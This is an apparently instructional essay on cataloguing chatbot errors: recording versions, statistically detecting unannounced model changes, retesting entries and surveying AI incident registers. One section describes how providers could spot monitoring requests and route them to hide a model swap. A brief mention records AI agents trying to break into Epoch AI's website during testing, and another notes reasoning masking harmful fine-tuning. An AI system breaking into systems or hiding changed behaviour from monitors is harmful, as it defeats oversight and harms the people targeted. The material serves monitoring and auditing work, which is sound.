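| An undated screenshot | "Version and date unknown; posted online on 4 October 2026" |

For chatbots, the exact time of the answer is the most important detail to record, because the provider may later publish which version it was running. The editor should also copy any model name or mode shown, and save the release notes published just before and after the answer. These notes give a range of dates, but the provider may have made unlisted changes within it.

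If asked which version it is, a chatbot may give the wrong answer, because the model generates that answer in the same way as any other. The reply can be kept in the transcript but shouldn't be used to fill in the model field.

The editor also should not fill in a missing version with the snapshot that the API was serving on the same day. Running the question through the API is still worthwhile, particularly if the provider has an alias for its chatbot's model, but the editor should do it before the alias is switched to another model. Even then, the alias may not match the model that gave the answer exactly. Since August 2026, OpenAI has described chat-latest as the latest model available to paying ChatGPT users, so the editor can't tell from that description which model people with free accounts get.

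The user who reported ERR:214 had a free account, so the editor's 20 runs through the API can't give an error rate for the app. The entry needs a separate line for the app: "Seen once in the app on 1 October 2026; version unknown; recurrence rate not measured." If the editor later repeats the question in the app and gets 1932 every time, that result goes on its own dated line. It can't show that the provider corrected the error, because nobody knows whether the earlier and later answers came from the same model.

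## Detecting changes the provider has not announced

An editor who has only the provider's word for a version can still test the service from outside for changes in behaviour. The best-known early attempt dates from July 2023, when many users were complaining that GPT-4 had got worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. One task was to say whether a number was prime. In the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 primes fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

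All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks without checking anything. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a further test with 500 composite numbers. The March snapshot called almost every number prime, and the June snapshot called almost every number composite. Most of the apparent collapse in accuracy was therefore a switch from one guess to the other.

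Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. Always answering "prime" would have scored 50%, which suggests that the March snapshot was not just doing that. The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which are even or end in 5. The March snapshot could identify these easy cases, but the June snapshot answered "composite" for nearly every number.

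The scoring of computer code caused a similar dispute. Chen and colleagues counted a program as a success only if it ran exactly as GPT-4 wrote it, and the success rate on 50 problems fell from 52% to 10%. The June snapshot had put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. With the marks removed, the rate rose from 52% to 70%. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished the model's capability, which they thought had not declined, from its behaviour, which had clearly changed. A catalogue of errors records behaviour, because users who are told the wrong opening date for a bridge are helped little by the fact that another prompt would have produced the right one.

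Finding an unannounced change means testing the same model name at two different times. Neither side was trying to do this. OpenAI offered the two snapshots under separate dated names, so everyone knew they were different models. Willison (2023), a software developer, doubted that GPT-4 had declined at all and thought the lack of release notes might matter more.

### Comparing two sets of answers

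Since sampling alone makes answers vary, detecting a change requires testing whether they still come from the same distribution. Let $P$ be the distribution of answers to a fixed set of prompts at the start, and $Q$ the distribution later. A test measures how unlikely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if $P = Q$.

Suppose the editor of ERR:214 repeats the 20 runs a month later and gets the false year, 1923, three times instead of seven. A permutation test pools the 40 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 20, and measures how often the ten false answers divide at least as unevenly as seven and three. This happens 27% of the time, so the fall could easily be luck. That share is the p-value, and analysts usually want it below 5% or 1% before they report a change.

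Monitoring an endpoint produces more false alarms than testing it once. An editor who tested an unchanged endpoint every hour and reported every p-value below 5% would raise about 438 false alarms a year. A very strict threshold would reduce false alarms but miss real changes. A test's power, the share of real changes it catches, depends on the size of the change and the number of answers.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a study of drift should first compare a model with itself. Chen and colleagues did this in one test, running an opinion survey twice on each of two snapshots of GPT-3.5. Between runs, 2.8% of the answers changed for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June one. Between the two snapshots, 27% changed, far more than chance variation would explain. Kaplan also wants studies that find no change to state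 how large a change they could have missed. None of the studies of deployed models that Kaplan reviewed stated this. One of them tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed within two months.

### Repeating a benchmark

The most obvious way to monitor a model is to give it the same test repeatedly. *ChatLog* (2023) did this with ChatGPT, using questions from 21 benchmarks in daily and monthly rounds. Chen and colleagues report that most of the shifts it found were below 5%.

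An exam score can stay steady while the answers behind it change, whether the questions are reworded or the model is updated. GPT-3.5's score on a US medical licensing exam fell by only 0.8 percentage points between the March and June 2023 snapshots, yet 27.9% of its answers were different. Any of those changes could have introduced or removed an error.

Long exams are also expensive to repeat. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, by Chauvin and colleagues, reports that the DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

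### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text of two sets of answers, so nobody has to mark them. One set comes from a reference, such as the weights that Meta publishes for its Llama models, and the other comes from the endpoint under test. Testers looking for a change over time can use the endpoint's own earlier answers as the reference.

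Their best test measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions where both have the same token. If each word and each year is one token, "It opened in 1932" and "It opened in 1923" match in three of four positions. The test then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

Here $\bar{k}_{PP}$ is the average similarity between two answers from the reference, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ is the same average for the endpoint, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ is the average similarity between an answer from the reference and one from the endpoint. If both sets come from the same distribution, answers resemble those in the other set as much as those in their own, and the result is close to zero. Shuffling answers between the sets, as in the bridge example, gives the p-value.

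Gao and colleagues tested for changes to a model by asking it to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia, with an average of ten answers per snippet. In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against alterations such as compressing the model or adding a hidden watermark to its text. They then tested 31 endpoints that served four Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights. Perplexity served a version of Llama 3 8B that was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

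The test is weaker against subtle changes. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that for smaller models it detected fewer than a fifth of switches to a compressed copy. They also trained classifiers to tell compressed models' texts from the originals', but these did no better than chance.

Detecting a complete swap of one model for another is now very cheap. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask an endpoint to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, even when the prompt requests a random choice, and those options differ from model to model. Five such prompts with 50 answers each distinguished 16 recent models from one another in nearly all cases, including models from the same family. For the four models whose costs they calculated, an audit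 cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. The comparison needs a trusted set of answers from the real model, which costs up to about a dollar to collect but can be reused for many audits.

### Tracking log probabilities

Output text shows only which tokens the software picked. Log probabilities also show how likely other tokens were, so a single request gives much more information. Chauvin and colleagues send the prompt "x", ask for one token of output, and save the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens. Providers that offer log probabilities return them for between five and 20 tokens.

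The values differ slightly between identical requests because of batching and differences between machines, so one comparison isn't enough. Chauvin and colleagues repeat the request, average the log probability of each token, and do the same again later. Their statistic is the mean absolute difference between the averages:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

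Here $n$ is the number of different tokens seen, and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the earlier and later requests. If a token is missing from a response, the method assigns it the lowest log probability in that response, because the missing value can't be higher.

An invented example with two tokens and three requests on each date shows how it works:

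| Request | Log probability of "Hello" | Log probability of "Hi" |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 1 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| Monday, 2 | −0.52 | −1.46 |
| Monday, 3 | −0.48 | −1.54 |
| **Monday average** | **−0.50** | **−1.50** |
| Friday, 1 | −0.60 | −1.30 |
| Friday, 2 | −0.62 | −1.26 |
| Friday, 3 | −0.58 | −1.34 |
| **Friday average** | **−0.60** | **−1.30** |

The averages differ by 0.10 for "Hello" and 0.20 for "Hi", so $S$ is 0.15. To find the p-value, the permutation test divides the six requests into two groups of three in all 20 possible ways. The real division and the same division with the groups swapped give 0.15, and the others give at most 0.09. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 10%.

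Monday's and Friday's values don't overlap, but three requests per date are too few for the result to meet the usual 5% threshold. With ten per date, there would be 184,756 possible divisions, and an equally clean separation would give a p-value of about 0.001%. In practice, the software tries a random sample of the divisions instead of all of them.

Chauvin and colleagues checked the method on five small open models, which they altered in 58 ways each, from heavy damage to a single step of extra training on one conversation. They scored each method on how well it told altered models from unaltered ones, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect. They also estimated what hourly checks would cost at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

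| Method | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Repeating 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Log probability tracking's lead over the algebra questions is small enough to be chance, but it costs less than a thousandth as much. It was also clearly better at finding the smallest changes, and could usually detect even a single step of training. All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a common form of light retraining that alters the model much less.

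### What four months of monitoring found

The checks were cheap enough for Chauvin and colleagues to run every hour for more than four months in 2025, on 189 endpoints from ten providers. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

The endpoints were observed for a combined 42.8 years, which gives a rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes occurred independently and at this constant rate, an endpoint would have a probability of $e^{-0.86}$, or about 42%, of going a year without one. We would then expect more than half of a catalogue's entries to describe a system that had changed within a year.

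That average hides large differences between providers. The last column applies the same calculation to four of them:

| Provider | Endpoints | Years of observation | Changes | Estimated chance of a year without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 | 11% |
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 | 43% |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 | 70% |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | At least 65% |

Seeing no change from OpenAI in 6.9 years could be luck, and it rules out only rates above about 0.43 changes a year, with 95% confidence. The xAI figure is very uncertain because it is based on one change.

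Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, accounted for 34 of the 37 changes. They also made up most of the sample, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had three changes in 11.3 years of observation, while the other seven providers, which mainly host open models, had 34 in 31.5 years, about four times the rate. An editor can keep an exact copy of an open-weight model, but a host can still change what it serves under the same name.

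Changes are also unevenly spread across endpoints and can be related. Some endpoints changed three times within a few months, and two of the changes on free endpoints also appeared on the paid endpoints for the same models. One decision by a provider can therefore affect many catalogue entries at once.

The count also depends heavily on the alarm threshold. Chauvin and colleagues flagged a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. A value of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The shift of 0.15 in the worked example would not have triggered an alarm. The strict rule was sensible for hourly checks, but it made the field monitoring much less sensitive than the laboratory test, so smaller changes probably went uncounted.

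### Monitoring without log probabilities

Most endpoints can't be monitored this way. On OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned log probabilities. Anthropic's API did not offer them when Cai and colleagues compared providers in March 2025.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At very low temperatures, even a small change to the model can greatly alter how often each token appears. Suppose a change puts one token's score ahead by 0.05. By the softmax formula, its probability at temperature 1 rises from 50% to only 51.2%, which would take thousands of answers to detect. At temperature 0.01, it rises to 99.3%, and a handful of answers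 will show that the other token has almost vanished.

These prompts are easy to find. The software sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one first token. It then collects 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a baseline, and later compares three new answers per prompt with that baseline. On altered open models, this method scored 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best version of model equality testing scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

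Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found border inputs on more than three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog independently confirmed one of these, stating that on 29 January 2026 the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer model twice the size. Although the company had announced this change, the method detected it from the answers alone.

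Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the earlier rate, but the two rates aren't comparable because the studies used different alarm rules and the later one chose mainly cheap endpoints. The method works best at or near temperature 0, a setting that most of the commercial services Suzuki tested in October 2026 reject or ignore. It also requires access to the first token the model generates, so the search for border inputs failed on two endpoints on Amazon's cloud that hid the model's reasoning.

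### What an alarm leaves open

None of these methods can identify the cause of a change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours and adds up the evidence over time. In December 2025 it flagged a change at a host called Parasail. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched hardware providers. New weights, a new system prompt or a compressed model could have set off the same alarm. Miao and colleagues found that changed settings could make an endpoint fail their test even when the model stayed the same.

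An endpoint can also be constantly unstable. Leshin and colleagues monitored the open model Kimi K2 on several hosts in November 2025. On DeepInfra, nearly every check triggered an alarm, while the service run by the model's developer, Moonshot, triggered none. Logging each of DeepInfra's alarms as a new version would be misleading, because they may only reflect requests going to a mix of different machines.

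An alarm doesn't show whether a particular false claim is affected either. A change in how a model responds to "x" is good evidence that something about the system is different, but the model may still give 1923 for the Ostrey Bridge just as often as before. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap on programming problems. The editor has to rerun the entry to see whether the error has changed.

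The lack of an alarm does not prove that a model is unchanged, because some faults affect only part of the traffic. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A monitor that sent only a few requests could easily have missed them if most of those requests reached unaffected servers.

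Reasoning can also hide a change. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers to test questions matched those of a model trained on correct advice until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Where a service offers both modes, a monitor should test both.

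The easier methods don't work for most chatbots, because the apps don't return log probabilities or let users set the temperature, and, as with ERR:214, a test of the API can't replace a test of the app. An editor can still put a fixed set of questions to the app from a fresh account and compare the text of its answers. That takes far more work, and a change in web search results or the system prompt could look just like a new model.

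### Evasion and missing ground truth

A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the monitor's requests and treat them differently. Requests such as "What model are you?", a well-known benchmark question or the single letter "x" sent every hour are easy to spot. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could send such requests to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. The provider could also use the cheaper model for a random fraction of all requests, which would make the change harder for any test to detect.

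Monitors can make evasion harder by changing their prompts and mixing in ordinary questions, but this is more difficult when a test relies on a small set of border inputs. Chauvin and colleagues argue that treating monitors differently could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught doing so would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

Providers can also make monitoring more expensive without intending to deceive. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, where the monitor had been requesting one, though OpenAI's own API still allowed one. Contracts are another obstacle, as Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broad bans on competitive use.

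The hardest problem is finding out how often the alarms are right. Researchers can count hits and misses in a laboratory, where they make the changes themselves, but only the provider knows when a commercial endpoint has changed. Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Nobody outside these companies can therefore tell how many of the 37 alarms were false, or how many real changes the monitor missed.

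An entry should record such an alarm as a "suspected change", with the time of the last normal check, the time of the alarm, the method and the threshold. If the provider later confirms or explains the change, the editor can add the cause and the source.

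## Retesting entries after an update

Suppose the provider of Example Chat releases a new snapshot, example-chat-2026-11-17, and announces that it will withdraw the August snapshot at the end of January. Every API measurement in ERR:214 describes the August snapshot. The editor has until the end of January to check whether the new snapshot also dates the Ostrey Bridge to 1923, and to compare the two while both still run.

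The editor should retest an entry when the provider announces an update or says it has corrected the error, or when a monitor raises an alarm. Since monitors miss some changes, the editor should also retest on fixed dates, perhaps every three months.

### The procedure

A retest has four steps:

1. Check that the reference source is still current.
2. Run the old and new snapshots at the same times, with the same settings and wordings and the same number of runs for each wording.
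3. Sort every answer as the listed false claim, a correct answer, another false claim or no answer.
4. Add a dated line to the entry with the counts and a status, and leave the older lines as they are.

The first step, checking that the answer key is still current, is easy to skip. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian medical rules. One question asked how long an Aboriginal teenager should have preventive treatment after an episode of acute rheumatic fever. The answer key gave a minimum of ten years or until age 21, from a 2017 review, but the national guideline had cut the ten years to five in 2020. Until Epstein corrected the key, the benchmark marked 19 models wrong for giving the current rule and eight right for giving the old one. The benchmark's software fetches each source again and looks for the quoted sentence, but this can't catch an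 outdated answer if the old review still contains the sentence.

The second step keeps the editor from mistaking a change in wording for a change in the model. In the earlier test, 1923 came up in 75% of runs under one wording and 10% under another. If the editor used the first wording more on the old snapshot and the second more on the new one, the overall rate would fall even if the model had not changed.

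The third step shows whether one error has replaced another. If the new snapshot never answers 1923 but often answers 1935, users are no better off, and the editor should update ERR:215 as well.

| Status | When to assign it |
|---|---|
| Still recurs | The model makes the false claim, at a rate not clearly different from before |
| Rate changed | The model makes the false claim, but clearly more or less often |
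| Not observed | None of the planned runs produced the claim |
| Cannot be tested | The endpoint no longer offers the model |

A status of "not observed" should be listed with the number of runs, since even 50 runs without the error rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 6%. Each status applies to one model on one endpoint, so the new snapshot gets its own line. Epstein treats scores the same way, adding a row for each newer model without replacing older ones.

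### Comparing two rates

Suppose the August snapshot answers 1923 in 14 of 50 runs and the November snapshot in five of 50. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of runs and $p$ the rate in all the runs together, the usual test statistic is

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $p$ is 19 in 100, so $z = 0.18/0.078$, or about 2.3. If the two snapshots had the same true rate, a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time. The permutation test, which is more exact for small counts, gives 4%. On its own, this result is reasonable evidence that the rate has fallen, so the entry's status would be "rate changed".

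However, fifty runs can easily miss a change of this size. If the true rates were 28% and 10%, the test would detect the difference only about 63% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 28% to 14%, the editor would need about 130 runs on each snapshot.

Some testers use far fewer runs. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose a routine for companies that build on hosted models. A company writes down what the model must do, tests each category of risk separately, and holds back an update that misses its thresholds. In a trial, they ran each of 25 prompts three to five times. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of an unannounced change. Chance could explain it just as well, since an error that occurs in 20% of runs won't appear in a set of five about a third of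 the time. Chishti and colleagues leave open how many runs are needed.

### A thousand entries at once

If a catalogue has 1,000 entries and the update affects none of them, testing each one at the 5% level will still flag about 50 as changed.

The Holm correction, which Epstein used to compare 378 pairs of models, is a strict remedy that keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The editor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/1,000, the second with 0.05/999 and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. With 50 runs on each snapshot, even a fall from 14 false answers to none would be borderline.

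The Benjamini–Hochberg correction suits a catalogue better because it limits the share of false alarms among the reported changes. The editor finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is no more than $0.05k/1{,}000$, and reports the $k$ entries with the smallest p-values as changed. Suppose 200 entries have p-values of 0.01 or less. Unchanged entries would account for about ten of these at most, so at least 95% of the 200 should be real changes. ERR:214, with a p-value of about 0.02, would count as changed only if more than 400 entries had p-values that low. Otherwise its status stays "still recurs", with both counts shown.

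The editor can also rerun the flagged entries. Fresh runs on both snapshots would clear all but two or three of the 50 false alarms. Reusing the old snapshot's first results would clear fewer, because wherever its error count was unusually high, the new snapshot would again look better.

### The share of answers that differ

For a whole catalogue, a single number can show how much an update changed. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define behavioural drift between versions $t$ and $t+1$ as

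$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)]$$

where $x$ is a request and $g_t(x)$ is the kind of outcome that version $t$ produces, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. If an update changes the outcome of 180 requests in 1,000, the drift is 18%.

The figure doesn't show whether the changes were for the better. If 100 answers went from wrong to right and 80 from right to wrong, accuracy would rise by only two percentage points. The figure also misses a switch from 1932 to 1923 when the outcomes are as broad as "answered" and "declined". Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend scoring correctness as well. The four categories in the third step of the retest would catch that switch.

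Sampling can also make an unchanged model appear to drift. If a model answers 1923 in 28% of runs and 1932 in the rest, two runs will disagree $2 \times 0.28 \times 0.72$, or about 40%, of the time. Epstein found that repeating a run of one model changed eight of 284 answers, even at temperature 0. The editor should therefore follow Kaplan's advice and compare two runs of the old snapshot first, then compare the old snapshot with the new one and treat only the additional disagreement as a possible effect of the update.

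### Whether false claims survive

Updates often correct old errors and introduce new ones. *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease* describes a test of ChatGPT-4 on the same 51 multiple-choice questions, repeated several times over six months. It got four wrong on day 15 and eight on day 180. Only one of the four earlier errors remained, and seven were new. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

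Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, guarded against this by running 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times on each of four small open models. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 percentage points higher than Llama 3, but Cacioli classed only 11.0% of the questions as reliably better and 10.3% as reliably worse. Qwen3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen2.5, with 15.3% of questions better and 12.7% worse.

These shares are probably too high. For the Llama models, a difference of two correct answers in ten was enough to count as a reliable change. On a question that a model gets right half the time, two sets of ten runs differ by at least that much about half the time without any update. Cacioli shuffled the version labels to see how many changes chance would produce. For Llama, 321 questions improved and 270 got worse, while chance would rarely produce more than 229 in either direction. Half of the Llama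 questions classed as changed differed by at least five correct answers in ten, which is hard to explain by chance. For Qwen, the number of questions that got worse, 254, was within the range expected by chance.

Researchers call a change from a right answer to a wrong one a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen2.5 named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, matching the benchmark's answer, and Qwen3 named the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that would predict such flips. On one set of multiple-choice questions, low confidence in the new model predicted them fairly well among questions the old model had got right, scoring 0.82 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. Among all questions, it scored only 0.59 to 0.63. An editor therefore can't rely on the model's confidence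 to choose which entries to retest, and should start with the errors that could do the most harm.

The number of flips varies greatly between updates. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked successive models to grade how well passages answered search queries, using the same prompt for each model. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, 2.3% of the grades went from right to wrong. Between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, 28% did. The paper describes these figures as shares of the older model's correct grades, but GPT-5 Mini's accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower, which is possible only if the 28% is a share of all grades. GPT-5 Mini therefore got wrong nearly half of the grades that GPT-4o Mini had got right. With a more structured prompt, the 28% fell to 11.5%.

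A type of error can persist after individual examples of it disappear. For example, models sometimes tell programmers to install software packages that don't exist. A 2024 study found that 5.2% of the packages commercial models mentioned were invented. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested five newer models on about 40,000 of that study's programming prompts and found rates between 3.6% and 5.0%.

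### Errors that many models share

An update is less likely to remove an error that many models make, since the cause probably lies in sources they all learned from. In Epstein's test, all 28 models wrongly answered one question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation, and 25 gave the earlier Australian rule. All 28 answered correctly when the question included the current rule. Churilov found 104 invented package names that all five models tested suggested.

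*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models are more likely to share the same wrong answer when they err, as are models from the same company.

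The 87% counts only models that got the question wrong, so it isn't directly comparable with the result from Tan and colleagues that Llama3.1-70B shared only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's repeated errors. The 9.6% includes questions that Llama3.1-70B got right. Multiple-choice questions also offer few wrong options, so some agreement is inevitable. When an editor finds a new false claim, it is worth testing other models for it too.

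### When publishing an entry changes it

A provider that reads the catalogue can change how its model answers the listed question without correcting the underlying error. In *Large Language Models like ChatGPT say The Darnedest Things*, Marcus and Davis describe an early case. After users published sexist and racist answers from ChatGPT, OpenAI quickly patched it to give a largely canned refusal to such prompts. ChatGPT then answered that race and gender should not be used to judge scientists. People got around the patch by asking indirectly, and some harmless questions got absurdly cautious answers.

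The editor can keep some wordings of a question unpublished to test whether an update fixed the error only under the listed wording. Suppose the wrong answer "1923" falls from 14 in 50 runs to none under the listed wording, but only from 42 in 150 to 39 in 150 across three unpublished wordings. The provider has probably changed the response to the listed wording alone, and the status should be "not observed under the listed wording; still recurs under others". If the rate had fallen under all four wordings, a real correction would be more likely.

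Published questions can also enter the training data of later models. If the error concerns a single fact, this may fix it, because a model that learns 1932 from the catalogue will give users the right year. But the entry no longer shows how well the model knows other bridges. If the question tests a skill, such as counting, the model may learn that one answer and still count badly. Churilov warns that the 2024 prompts may have entered newer models' training data, which would make their error rates look too low.

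Publishing a fact check doesn't guarantee that a model's errors will be corrected either. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several AI models about fake content and false claims circulating online. The models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact wrote about the fake content and claims.

Some benchmarks keep most of their questions private to avoid these problems. Epstein published 30 questions and held back 112. On average, models scored 3.8 percentage points lower on the public questions, so publication does not seem to have raised their scores. This is weak evidence, because the two sets contain different questions.

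Hiding questions makes mistakes in them harder to find. Any doctor could have spotted the wrong answer about rheumatic fever because it was in a public question. Readers can't check the 112 hidden questions this way, and one doctor wrote all the answer keys without independent review. The provider also receives the hidden questions whenever the editor runs the test.

A rotating set is a reasonable compromise. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on a permanent set of requests and a fresh one. For ERR:214, the editor could publish five wordings and hide five, then publish two of the hidden ones after each update and write two replacements. The editor would need to run each replacement on the old snapshot too, so that the results can be compared. The editor can also publish a hash of the hidden wordings, with random text added so that nobody can guess them. When the wordings are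 published, anyone can check that the editor didn't change them after seeing the results. The false claim, its source and all the counts should stay public.

A list of invented package names carries a different risk, because criminals can register the names and fill the packages with malware. Churilov's list was accidentally public for six months. In that time, about 1% of the names on the list were registered, and so were about 1% of the names not on it. The groups were small, so the comparison could have detected only a rise from 1% to about 10% or more. Churilov's latest version prints no new names that an outsider could register.

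### Entries about retired models

Claude 3 Haiku was available on Anthropic's own API until April 2026 and on Amazon's cloud until September. An entry for the model on Anthropic's API would have been marked "cannot be tested" in April, although the same claim could still have been tested through Amazon. Downloadable models avoid this problem, and Cacioli could still test Llama 3 two years after its release.

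An entry about a retired model is still evidence of the answers people got from the model while it was in use. People may have copied the false ones into documents that outlast the model. The entry can no longer show how the model would respond to a new wording, and the last measured error rate doesn't apply to the model's successor.

Old records are also useful for comparison. The 2024 study of invented packages found an average rate of 21.7% for open-source models. Churilov measured 4.8% for the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2 on the same prompts. This comparison didn't require rerunning the 2024 models, because the study's prompts and code were public along with its rates.

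Saved answers also let an editor correct a scoring mistake after the model is no longer available. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper had counted some real packages as invented. Rechecking the stored answers lowered every model's rate of invented packages by about a fifth, without any new runs. Epstein also rescored the stored answers about rheumatic fever against the corrected key. But Epstein had also asked the question with the outdated rule in the prompt, and rescoring could not show how the models would have answered with the current rule.

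When a provider announces that it will retire a model, the editor should run every wording one last time, including the hidden ones, and save the full answers.

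## Public registers and audits that already exist

The entry ERR:214 holds a question, a false answer, a source, a snapshot and a count of runs. No large public register of AI failures keeps records in this form. The registers' founders mostly wanted to record harms, and the organizations that measure how often chatbots give false answers publish their results separately, as audits.

Five registers come closest to a catalogue of errors. The AI Incident Database collects cases that people submit, as does AIAAIC, a repository run by independent researchers. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) gathers news reports automatically. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) also includes weaknesses that have not yet harmed anyone. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of court cases in which someone relied on material that an AI tool invented.

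| Register | What one record covers | Who reports | Who checks | Model version, prompt and reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | A harmful or nearly harmful event | Anyone | Two editors | Product or model if known; no field for the prompt or reruns |
| OECD monitor | An event or hazard in the news | News outlets | Software | No field for any of them |
| AIAAIC | An incident or controversy | Anyone | Its editors | Name of the system; no field for the prompt or reruns |
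| AVID | A vulnerability or hazard | Anyone | Its own team | Affected model; room for a measure of reproducibility |
| Charlotin's database | A court decision | Courts, through their rulings | Charlotin | AI tool if known; no field for the prompt or reruns |

### How large the registers are

The AI Incident Database had reached Incident 1828 by mid-November 2026. It holds fewer incidents than that because editors retire the numbers of duplicate records and redirect readers to the record they keep. Its *About* page credits Daniel Atherton, one of the two editors, with 902 new incidents, roughly half of the numbers issued. Anonymous contributors together account for 156. Having one person find and edit so many cases probably makes the records more consistent, but it also makes the collection depend heavily on where Atherton looks.

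The editors' guide by Atherton and McGregor recommends recording the system's name, its developer, the organization that used it and the harmed parties, along with a description of about 500 characters. Sometimes even the system's name is missing, as in Incident 1828, in which AI agents tried to break into the website of Epoch AI, a research organization, while another company was testing them. Epoch did not name the models because it had not verified which ones were involved.

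The OECD's monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in mid-November 2026. Software groups news articles about the same event, and AI writes the summary and assigns the labels. Because hazards count too, the entries for 10 November include a forecast of job losses in Germany over the next 15 years and a report on Microsoft's lobbying over imported computer parts. The labels can contradict the summaries. In one entry from 9 November, the summary describes significant financial fraud caused by hackers using AI in Hyderabad, but the event is labelled a hazard, with the explanation that nobody has reported any harm.

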